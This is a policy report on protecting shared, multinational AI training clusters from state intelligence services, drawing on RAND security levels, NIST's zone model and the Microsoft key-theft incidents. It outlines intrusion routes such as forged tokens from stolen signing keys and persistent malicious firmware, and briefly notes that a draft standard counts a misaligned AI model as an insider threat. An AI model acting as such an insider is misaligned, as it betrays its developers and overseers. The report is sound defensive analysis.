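# Security Requirements for Multinational Shared Training Clusters Against State-Level Intrusion

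## What a multinational shared training cluster is and what it holds

A training cluster is a group of computers connected closely enough to work as a single machine on one artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is shared when several firms or institutions, called tenants, depend on the same site, machines or staff. It is multinational when those tenants come from different countries, or when a company from one country runs the cluster in another. The operator is the organisation that administers the machines, and the host state is the country whose law governs the site.

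Such arrangements are common, partly because electricity, grid connections and building permits are slow to obtain in parts of the United States, while other governments offer cheap energy and quick approval (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 31 in the other regions it tracks. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Those figures cover data centres of every kind. Still, more than a quarter of the total is outside the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, and companies from both countries build there. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American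 and Chinese technology giants are each putting billions of dollars into enormous data centres in Malaysia.

The cluster exists to produce a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, so an intelligence service that copies the file gets the trained model without paying to train it.

### How a training run works

A model starts as a very large set of weights with random values. The training software feeds it a batch of data, compares its predictions with what the data contain, and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The software uses these results, called gradients, to adjust every weight slightly and reduce the error. It repeats this process, batch after batch, for weeks or months.

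No single chip could do the training in a useful time, so clusters use many accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, of which Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, which during training holds its share of the data, the weights and the gradients. Since each accelerator sees only part of the problem, they must all pool their gradients at every step before any of them can continue, which is why the wiring matters so much. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one kind of link that joins accelerators within a rack and another that joins the racks, at a scale of tens of thousands of chips. These links let one machine read and write another's memory directly, which is fast because it skips most of the checks in an ordinary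 network connection, so they suit machines that have every reason to trust each other.

At this scale, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Training software therefore usually writes checkpoints to storage at regular intervals. Each checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the state of the training, from which the run can resume. Newer techniques recompute only the lost piece of a step, so they rely less on checkpoints but do not replace them. This matters for security because a cluster in the middle of a run holds a series of copies of the model, some in the accelerators' memory and others on disk.

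### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones, a scheme that NIST first drew up for scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone contains the accelerators, the fast networks between them and the software libraries that training needs. The model weights are in use here and are usually unencrypted. The storage zone holds the training data and the checkpoints on several tiers, from fast local disks to cheap bulk storage for raw data. It also takes in data from outside systems and may send models to other parties.

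Users and administrators enter through the access zone, which checks who they are. It also contains the gateway that takes requests for finished models and the machines that move large volumes of data in and out of the site. Some high-security data centres can cap the speed of that traffic.

The operator runs the rest of the cluster from the management zone, including the scheduler that decides whose job runs where, the accounts, the configuration of machines and networks, and the logs. This control extends below the operating system. Each server's main board has a small service processor, connected to the management zone by a separate network, that lets an administrator restart the server or change the firmware it boots from. Whoever controls this zone can therefore probably gain control of the other three, given time.

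Most protective measures apply to a particular zone or its boundary. Controls on accounts and keys apply to the management zone. Tenant isolation and confidential computing (processing data inside protected hardware that the operator's own software cannot read) apply mainly to the computing zone. Caps on outgoing data apply where the access zone connects to outside networks.

The map covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel project, but a state-level attacker, meaning an intelligence service or a body with comparable means, can use any of those. The map also shows only one set of zones under one operator. The draft discusses tenants who share hardware but not which zones they share, which is a useful question for a multinational cluster. The analysis below applies NIST's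 zones in a way that NIST itself has not.

### Forms of sharing

In colocation, the loosest form, several companies rent space in one building for their own machines and share its power, cooling and network connections. A tenant can keep all four zones to itself and share only the building, which the NIST draft leaves out. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity, which suggests that the typical colocation site is much smaller than the campuses big technology companies build for themselves. They warn that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. They name no building where this has happened, and because landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, nobody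 outside the industry can say how common it is.

Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, is a convenient example because its plans to list on the stock market have made its business unusually visible. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) reports that it has 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity, of which 165 megawatts are in colocation centres. The Next Web (2026) reported that Nscale has also agreed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Nvidia chips from late 2027 at the developer Start Campus's site in Sines, Portugal. There, an American tenant will depend on a British operator, which in turn depends on Start Campus for the site.

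With rented cloud capacity, the tenant brings data and code, and the operator owns the machines and runs the management zone for all tenants. Tenants may share networks and storage, and sometimes a single accelerator, which the operator can split into fractions. Nscale, for example, rents 2,304 Nvidia B200 accelerators in Norway to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that the chips are at Glomfjord. The contract is with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Nscale's prospectus does not mention ByteDance by name.

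A cluster of 2,304 chips is small by the standards of the largest training runs, but its operator, Nscale, serves a Chinese company and two American ones, at separate sites. 杨 (2026), in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*, reported that the American AI developer Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion for capacity at a campus in West Virginia that should open in 2028, and that Microsoft has added more than 30,000 chips to its lease at Narvik in Norway. More such deals may follow. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes a plan by Tencent, another Chinese technology company, to use about 6,000 chips in Indonesia. New American export limits may slow these deals, since Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt to shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*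 (2026).

A third form is a campus in one country run by a firm from another. Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is the largest current case. The Emirati AI company G42 builds the 1-gigawatt cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the official Emirati account, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Cisco, Nvidia and Japan's SoftBank are partners. The cluster is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The two governments have attached conditions to the campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first gigawatt costs $30 billion, and 200 megawatts are due to start up in 2026, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks,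 sources say* (2026). Emirati officials plan to spread the later phases over several sites after Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states, according to the same report, which is based on six unnamed sources.

It is unclear how much training will happen there. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* stresses computing power for users within 2,000 miles, which suggests the site will be used to answer queries with finished models. The distinction has a limited effect on the risk of theft, because a machine that answers queries also needs the weights in its memory.

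Public supercomputers are the most thoroughly shared. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which the European Union and its participating states fund together, gives researchers and companies from those states time on its machines. One of them, JUPITER, has about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany operates it, and EuroHPC and German public bodies paid for it. On such machines, users from many countries log in through the same access zone, send jobs to the same scheduler and usually keep their files on common storage, so all four zones are shared. However, these users tend to bring less that a foreign intelligence service would badly want, although that could change as public machines take on more commercial AI work.

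The last form is only a proposal so far. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would bring the largest training runs together at a few facilities with extensive security. Part of his argument is that if costs keep rising as they have, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no single company could afford. Belfield concedes that the case weakens if progress comes to depend less on computing power, or if training spreads over many sites. Unlike in every other form, the members would share the weights themselves, so keeping tenants apart would not protect the weights from other members. Putting all the best models in a few places would also give an attacker fewer places to try.

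### What is worth stealing or spoiling

The first asset is the model weights, which contain the result of the whole run. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, give some idea of what stolen weights are worth. Guo and Tomlinson observe that such models let people use advanced AI without training it from scratch and adapt it quickly to their own purposes. A thief would have the same advantages, but running a large model takes many accelerators and some engineering skill, and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

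Weights also take up a lot of storage. For example, a model with a trillion weights fills a two-terabyte file in a common format that uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. A checkpoint is larger because it also holds the state of the training. A widely used training method keeps two running averages for every weight, and if the software stores the weight and both averages at 32 bits each, the checkpoint needs twelve bytes per weight, or twelve terabytes in total. The two-terabyte weight file fits on a portable drive that someone could carry out of the building, but copying it out over a slow, closely monitored network link would take a long time.

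Training data is costly to collect and clean, and may include material that the tenant has promised to keep private. Code is smaller and easier to steal. Research know-how, meaning knowledge of which methods work and which expensive experiments failed, is spread across notes, logs and employees' memories. In one way it may be worth more than the weights, because a rival could use it to train new models, not just copy an existing one.

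An attacker may also prefer sabotage to theft. Brookings lists sabotage and covert manipulation of AI systems alongside theft, and Guo and Tomlinson add the poisoning of training data, which means altering it so that the model learns the wrong things. Sabotage could be hard to recognise because accelerators sometimes return wrong results without any error message, a fault known as silent data corruption. An operator who finds a damaged run may have trouble telling whether a faulty chip or an attacker caused it.

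### Who has to trust whom

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" on shared infrastructure. Tenants and users need their data and applications to stay private, model owners need to protect their weights from theft and sabotage, and the operator has to protect the site from whatever code the tenants bring. Each party must let in others it cannot fully check. The term comes from NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, where the model's owner cannot trust even the administrator of the machines running it. The problem is real, though NVIDIA benefits from concern about it because it sells hardware meant to solve it.

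NIST's scheme best fits running finished models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* names nearly the same parties (a model owner, a data owner and a service provider) specifically for that setting, as when a hospital sends its records to somebody else's model on a third company's machines. In training, the tenant is usually the model owner, so two of NIST's three parties merge. The other tenants become the third party, each of which has a model to protect and is a possible threat to the others. This extends NIST's scheme, but a cluster shared by competing developers can hardly do without the extension.

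A multinational cluster also involves governments. Brookings points out that the host state may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that expensive, immovable buildings give it leverage in a dispute. The host is also responsible for the site's physical safety, but states have not always managed to protect data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

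The tenants' home states are the other addition. A home state may regard its companies' models as national assets and try to protect them abroad, or it may make use of those companies. Shah and Feldman's worry about the Chinese tenant in the next rack is about Beijing, whose intelligence laws bind Chinese firms. Home and host states can also depend on each other. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* foresees an uneven dependence in which Washington relies on the Gulf states to expand AI quickly, and they rely on Washington for the technology.

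Five governments have an interest in the cluster at Glomfjord, though it is fairly small. Norway hosts it, the tenant is Chinese and contracts through a company in Singapore, the operator is British, and the chips fall under American export rules. Fewer governments are involved in Abu Dhabi, but the host state and the business partner are hard to separate because the man who controls G42 is also the UAE's national security adviser.

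## State-level attackers and the RAND security levels

Whether a shared cluster is safe from a government depends on which government it is and how hard it tries. AI companies and officials mostly discuss this using a scale from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades attackers from one to five and sets a matching level of defence for each. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report is written for a company guarding its own model. It considers five settings, from training to customers running the model on their own machines, but none of them is a cluster with several owners.

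### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attacks by their strength, which it calls operational capacity (OC). Each grade covers operations up to roughly the strength of a reference team with a stated size, budget and time frame.

| Grade | RAND's title | Reference team | Time | Budget | What the team starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
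| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
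| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to build, and the same state resources |

At OC4, the budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would barely cover wages. These attackers are dangerous mainly because they can use what the state already owns without charging it to the operation. RAND makes a similar point about estimates of attack costs. A state can reuse a tool many times, so each additional attack costs far less than developing the tool did.

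The grades describe operations, and a single intelligence service runs operations at several grades. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The attacker a site faces therefore depends on what the site holds. A university supercomputer might face nothing above OC3 for years, then draw a much stronger attacker once a leading company starts training on it. Few states can mount OC5 operations. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, presumably per year, so a single operation at the OC5 ceiling would cost more than a year's spending.

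### A level is a prediction

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five grades of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateur attempts, one at SL2 most professional but opportunistic attempts, one at SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading state services. RAND's wording for SL5 is weaker, saying only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by those services. RAND added that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

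A level is a prediction that an attacker of a certain strength would probably fail. For each level, RAND also lists benchmark measures, which it estimates to be the minimum for that level's goal. It warns that these benchmarks, which are easily mistaken for the levels themselves, are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that carelessly installs everything on the SL4 list may still lose its weights to a criminal gang, and another may reach the SL4 goal with measures that are not on the list.

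The prediction also concerns one operation at a time. If, for illustration, an SL4 site defeated nine out of ten standard state operations and a state made ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. RAND gives no such figures, but it cautions that repeated attempts raise the odds that one will succeed. Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from each one, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly the chance of stopping every attempt can fall.

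To work out what a defence must cover, RAND collected 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories.

| RAND's category | Vectors | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making a machine obey the attacker |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Obtaining passwords or keys that already work |
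| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Defeating whatever checks identities |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Reaching the weights where the main defences do not apply |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Using weaknesses of AI software, or copying a model through its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and reaching isolated systems |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting to the machines themselves, by stealth or force |
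| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through vendors, equipment or outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruiting, pressuring or planting people |

These categories are often independent routes to the weights, and RAND concludes that extra spending on one does not make up for a gap in another. A site is therefore roughly as secure as its weakest category. For example, guards and locked racks do not prevent distillation, which copies a model through the answers it gives in normal service. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies warned in September 2026 that AI companies in China were distilling American models.

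RAND's experts also scored how feasible each attack vector is for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Eight vectors received the lowest feasibility score for every attacker up to OC3 and higher scores for state operations. A company that guards against states therefore cannot ignore these eight, as it could if it guarded only against criminals.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but much less about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the strongest states. The areas of disagreement are also where a shared site in a foreign country differs most from a company's own building, so RAND's scores are least certain where a multinational cluster needs them.

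### The SL5 Standard and the levels for know-how

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. The draft starts from OC5, the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, and defines it almost word for word as RAND does, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on it with up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

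Version 0.1 is mainly concerned with a company close to automating AI research, because a model that can speed up the development of better models would be worth an OC5 operation to a rival state. It therefore covers more than RAND's 2024 report, which dealt only with the theft or copying of weights. It adds research, software, and the data that go into a model and the outputs that come out, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. It also treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that threat.

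Each organisation decides which of its models need SL5 protection. That works when a cluster has a single owner, but two tenants sharing a cluster may decide differently. One then needs a site that can resist OC5, while the other has no reason to pay for it or accept the restrictions. The standard has no rule for this case, which Thiergart and colleagues did not set out to cover.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Drawing on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. They also defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five grades of attacker. These levels apply in addition to suitable protection for the weights. A company that thinks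 spies are more likely to go after its weights might, for example, choose the fourth level for the weights and the second for its insights.

The experts in the study judged human intelligence gathering the most serious threat. An important idea can leak in a conversation at a party. Some attack vectors looked feasible even for amateurs because they depend on the defender's mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the main defence is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that no one can give away all of it. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through a separate supply channel.

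RAND has not extended its scheme to count each tenant of a shared cluster as a compartment. If each tenant did count as one, an ordinary shared cluster would fail ISL5, because the operator's administrators work across all the tenants and the operator usually buys the hardware for everybody. A tenant that wants ISL5 protection for its methods would need its own administrators and suppliers, which comes close to having its own cluster.

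### Where AI companies stand

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, including that of G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi cluster, and identifies the security of model weights as a common element. The promises vary a good deal. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's standard for its more capable models aimed to protect strongly against most attackers, but not against state programmes that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind recommended something like SL4 once humans are barely involved in AI research, and AI Lab Watch stresses that these were only recommendations.

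Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, is harsher in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo points out that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. Both accounts describe policies that the companies may since have replaced.

In *Security*, a conference talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were far behind. She called this her own estimate, since no company publishes such a rating. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at about SL3.

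The newest figures were reported on 4 December 2026 by the Financial Times, which cited two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic as saying that both companies stood at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic objected because RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the report.

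Faisal also describes a risk report, published in August 2026, in which Anthropic calls its security insufficient for its most capable models. The company says its safeguards don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that bar. Anonymous ratings by outsiders would be weak evidence on their own, but Anthropic's statement supports them and is better evidence, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. If the estimates are about right, the leading companies have moved up very little in a year and a half, while their models became far more worth stealing.

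These ratings cover only AI companies, not shared sites or operators such as Nscale. A company at SL3 in its own buildings may therefore be renting capacity at a site whose security level no outsider has estimated.

### What AI does to the scale

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 attacker grades with the same figures. However, the reference teams consist of people, and AI can now do part of their work. Thiergart gave an early example in her talk. A week earlier, somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. People in the field had until then considered this a fairly high bar for a model.

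Warnings have since become more urgent. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter calling on governments and companies to act at once. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. This matters at every security level, since even RAND's SL1 benchmark includes encrypted weights. The NSA also says that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A model sent across a border between two sites today could be among that data.

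The published scores do not yet reflect attackers' use of AI, so readers should probably rate some attackers a grade higher. A criminal gang of ten that does much of its work with AI could approach the technical effort of a 100-person state operation. It would still lack the other things in RAND's definition of OC4, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. AI therefore narrows the gap between criminals and states in hacking, but changes it little where an attack depends on law, territory or physical force. Defenders can use AI too, but Nevo expects them to adopt it more slowly because they have to test and approve new tools before relying on them.

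### Four ways in

RAND mostly considers a foreign state that tries to copy a company's weights in secret. On a shared cluster, the attacking state has more places to start from and may not be foreign. RAND's nine categories still cover what an attacker can do, but not the attacker's position relative to the tenants. This section extends RAND's analysis by grouping the threats according to four such positions.

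A state can attack a shared cluster from outside, over the networks, as it would any company. Sharing makes this worse in two ways. First, more tenants give more states a reason to try. In the illustration above, one state with ten attempts left the site a 35 percent chance of avoiding a breach, and three states with ten attempts each would leave it about 4 percent. Second, every tenant faces the grade of attacker drawn by the one spies want most, even a small tenant that would not otherwise be a target. If that small tenant's security is poor, attackers may prefer to enter through it.

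A state can also attack through a tenant. The tenant may cooperate willingly, be compelled by its home country's law, or not know that someone has taken over its accounts. RAND places insiders at OC3 because they have good access but few resources. A tenant backed by a government would have an insider's access and a state's resources, which matches no row of the table. There is no public evidence that this has happened on a shared training cluster. How much such a tenant could reach depends on how well the operator separates the tenants.

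The operator's staff give attackers a third way in. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk even in a single company, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. A tenant can enforce such a limit on its own employees but cannot easily enforce it on the operator's. An administrator who controls the management zone may be able to reach several tenants' models, so a foreign service that recruits one could gain more than it would at a company with one model.

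Finally, the host state and the home states of the firms that supply the chips, software and building already have some control over the site. RAND covers suppliers in a separate category but says little about hosts, apart from a short passage noting that weights will be much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. The attacker grades are a poor guide to hosts, because a country whose hackers would rate OC3 abroad may need no hackers at home, where it can issue orders, station police and control the power supply. An inspection might be enough to steal from a site on its own territory, even if stealing from a foreign site might be beyond its ability.

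### Secure against which states

A requirement that a shared cluster be "secure against states" must specify which states, because the likely attackers depend on the tenant. At Glomfjord, the strongest intelligence service with a reason to spy on ByteDance is probably American, and three of the four ways in run through the United States or its close allies. Those countries would protect an American tenant with the same site, guards and software, whose main worry would be China.

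Government help makes the conflict sharper. RAND expects SL5 to require it, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without it. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), former White House official Brianna Rosen calls for the American government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. If American officials advised the operator of a mixed site, its American tenants would be safer from Beijing, but a Chinese tenant would reasonably conclude that its most capable adversary had been given inside access to the site.

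A usable requirement therefore has to specify the asset, its owner, the states it should be protected from and the attack routes covered. For example, it might call for SL4 protection of one tenant's weights against two named countries, whether they attack from outside, through another tenant or through the operator's staff, but exclude attacks by the host state. With three tenants and five interested governments, there are up to fifteen tenant-government pairs to cover or exclude. This is clumsy, but a single security level for the whole site would mean something different to each tenant.

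How well this works depends on who the tenants are. A group of allied countries, like the partnership that Belfield proposes, could probably agree on a common list of adversaries, although allies spy on each other too. Tenants whose governments regard each other as the main threat could not. SL3 may be the highest level they can all agree on, because it covers criminals and insiders, so no tenant's government has to be listed as an adversary. Above SL3, each tenant would need protection against a different set of states, including some that the operator, the host or another tenant depends on.

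### Is it worth trying?

One objection to all of this is that no commercial site can hold off a determined state, so requirements above SL3 are mostly theatre. It has respectable support. Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND itself cites breaches at American intelligence agencies, in Iran's nuclear programme, and at Google and Microsoft, all of which took security seriously. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states when they make it a priority. (At the other extreme, some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against everyone, which is hard to square with that list of breaches.)

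The objection is right about OC5 today, but it applies much less to the other grades, and most state operations are not OC5. If the top powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, a state targeting an SL4 site must use one of its few top-priority operations or go elsewhere. Some states, perhaps most, cannot run a top-priority operation at that level at all.

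Delaying theft also has value, which can be roughly quantified. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace holds, a state that needs 16 months longer to steal a model gets one it could by then have trained with a quarter of the original computing power, or an eighth after two years. Thiergart made the same case more loosely, telling her audience that they could at least make attacks "a lot more expensive".

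This reply has limits. Delay helps little if a stolen model is dangerous in itself, since a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous as it ages. Delay helps least against sabotage. Thiergart argued that if two countries are close to automating AI research, successful sabotage could make one of them lose the race, even if it recovered within months. Raising an attacker's costs is also harder than it looks, because a state can reuse tools it has already paid for. The defence raises costs much only where the state has to develop something new for that site.

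Rosen told the Financial Times that better security means isolating systems and restricting what employees can access, and Mehta notes that this could slow model development. Nevo adds that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind rivals that spend less on security. Both problems probably get worse on a shared site, where a tenant that pays for better guards or a stricter operator also protects its competitors.

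Extra protection makes theft slower and more expensive for an intelligence service that has to break in from abroad, but it helps least against the host state. The host government already controls the territory where the cluster sits, and most of the protections a tenant can buy against hackers do not change that.

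## Accounts, keys and the management layer

A foreign intelligence service without the host's powers has to get control of the machines some other way. On a shared cluster, most of that control is concentrated in the management layer, which consists of the accounts, keys, schedulers and service processors the operator uses to run every tenant's machines. An intruder who takes over this layer does not have to defeat any tenant's own defences, because the operator's tools already bypass them.

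### How the operator controls the machines

When someone logs in to a cluster, its identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user and lists what they may do. The user's software sends this token to the storage service, the scheduler and any other service it needs, so the user doesn't have to log in again each time.

The identity system signs every token with a secret key to prevent forgery, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A storage service can therefore verify a token quickly by itself, without asking whether the identity system ever issued it. However, a thief who has the secret key can write a valid token for any user the key covers. Changing every password on the cluster would not help, because forging a token this way doesn't require a password.

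The scheduler starts each tenant's software on the machines it has chosen and stops it when the time is up, so it needs authority on every machine and the ability to act for every tenant. Administrators also use tools that put the same software and settings on thousands of machines at once, because nobody could maintain a large cluster by hand. These tools can spread a malicious instruction just as quickly.

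Service processors are the lowest level of the management layer and can change a server's firmware (the software built into its hardware). Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, and that many ordinary security tools cannot detect it. Researchers have found flaws in service processors that exposed credentials or allowed full remote control. Guo and Tomlinson add that firmware attacks become feasible when a customer rents a whole server with full access. If the operator does not check the server before passing it on, the next tenant may inherit any malicious firmware the last one installed.

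One operator usually runs a single set of these management tools for all tenants, so an attacker who wants access to ten tenants can attempt one break-in against the operator instead of ten separate ones.

### The Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to get into the cloud mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people around the world, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

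The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that its business mail service also accepted those tokens, so the key opened essentially any mailbox on the service. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this kind after a large outage linked to the manual replacement process. It also had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still valid. The key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it, and would have opened only consumer accounts without the flaw.

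The State Department, a Microsoft customer, was the first to notice odd activity, on 15 June, and told Microsoft the next day. The department's staff had written their own alert using a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft sold only with a premium licence at the time. Microsoft took ten more days to realise that someone else was using its key.

Nobody has established publicly how or when the group obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider at the key's creation to an attack with a quantum computer, and was still working through them nine months later. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the text until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considers it unresolved whether the group took other keys. It points out that losing a key is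 far worse when the method is unknown, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

The attribution is firmer. The Board links the group to the Chinese government and to espionage, and the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA found the campaign consistent with a state actor. Google connected at least one entity tied to the group with the 2009 attacks on Google and dozens of other companies. Much of the evidence is not public, because the Board relies heavily on private briefings and anonymised sources. The group's links to the government also do not establish who ordered the campaign.

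Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft revoked the key, fixed the flaw, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other large cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked.

Warning the victims was slow. Only Microsoft could identify most of them, and some mistook its notices for spam. Legal restrictions at first kept Microsoft from telling government agencies which of their employees' personal email had been stolen, so it suggested that the government obtain a warrant. An operator with tenants from several countries could be subject to several such laws at once, so it would help to specify in its contracts whom it may warn and how quickly.

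### The 2024 intrusion into Microsoft

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected intruders whose attack had begun in late November. They had accessed a very small share of its corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and seem to have looked first for information about themselves. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) reported no evidence of access to customer environments, source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) revised part of this, reporting that the intruders had used information from the emails to access some source code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

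The stolen mail also contained secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, such as login details. CISA reported in its emergency directive *ED 24-02* that the intruders had taken correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies and were using such details to get into customers' systems, or trying to. It ordered the affected agencies to reset exposed credentials, search their logs for misuse and finish most of the work by 30 April. When it made the directive public, CISA (2024) warned that the theft might also have affected organisations outside the government.

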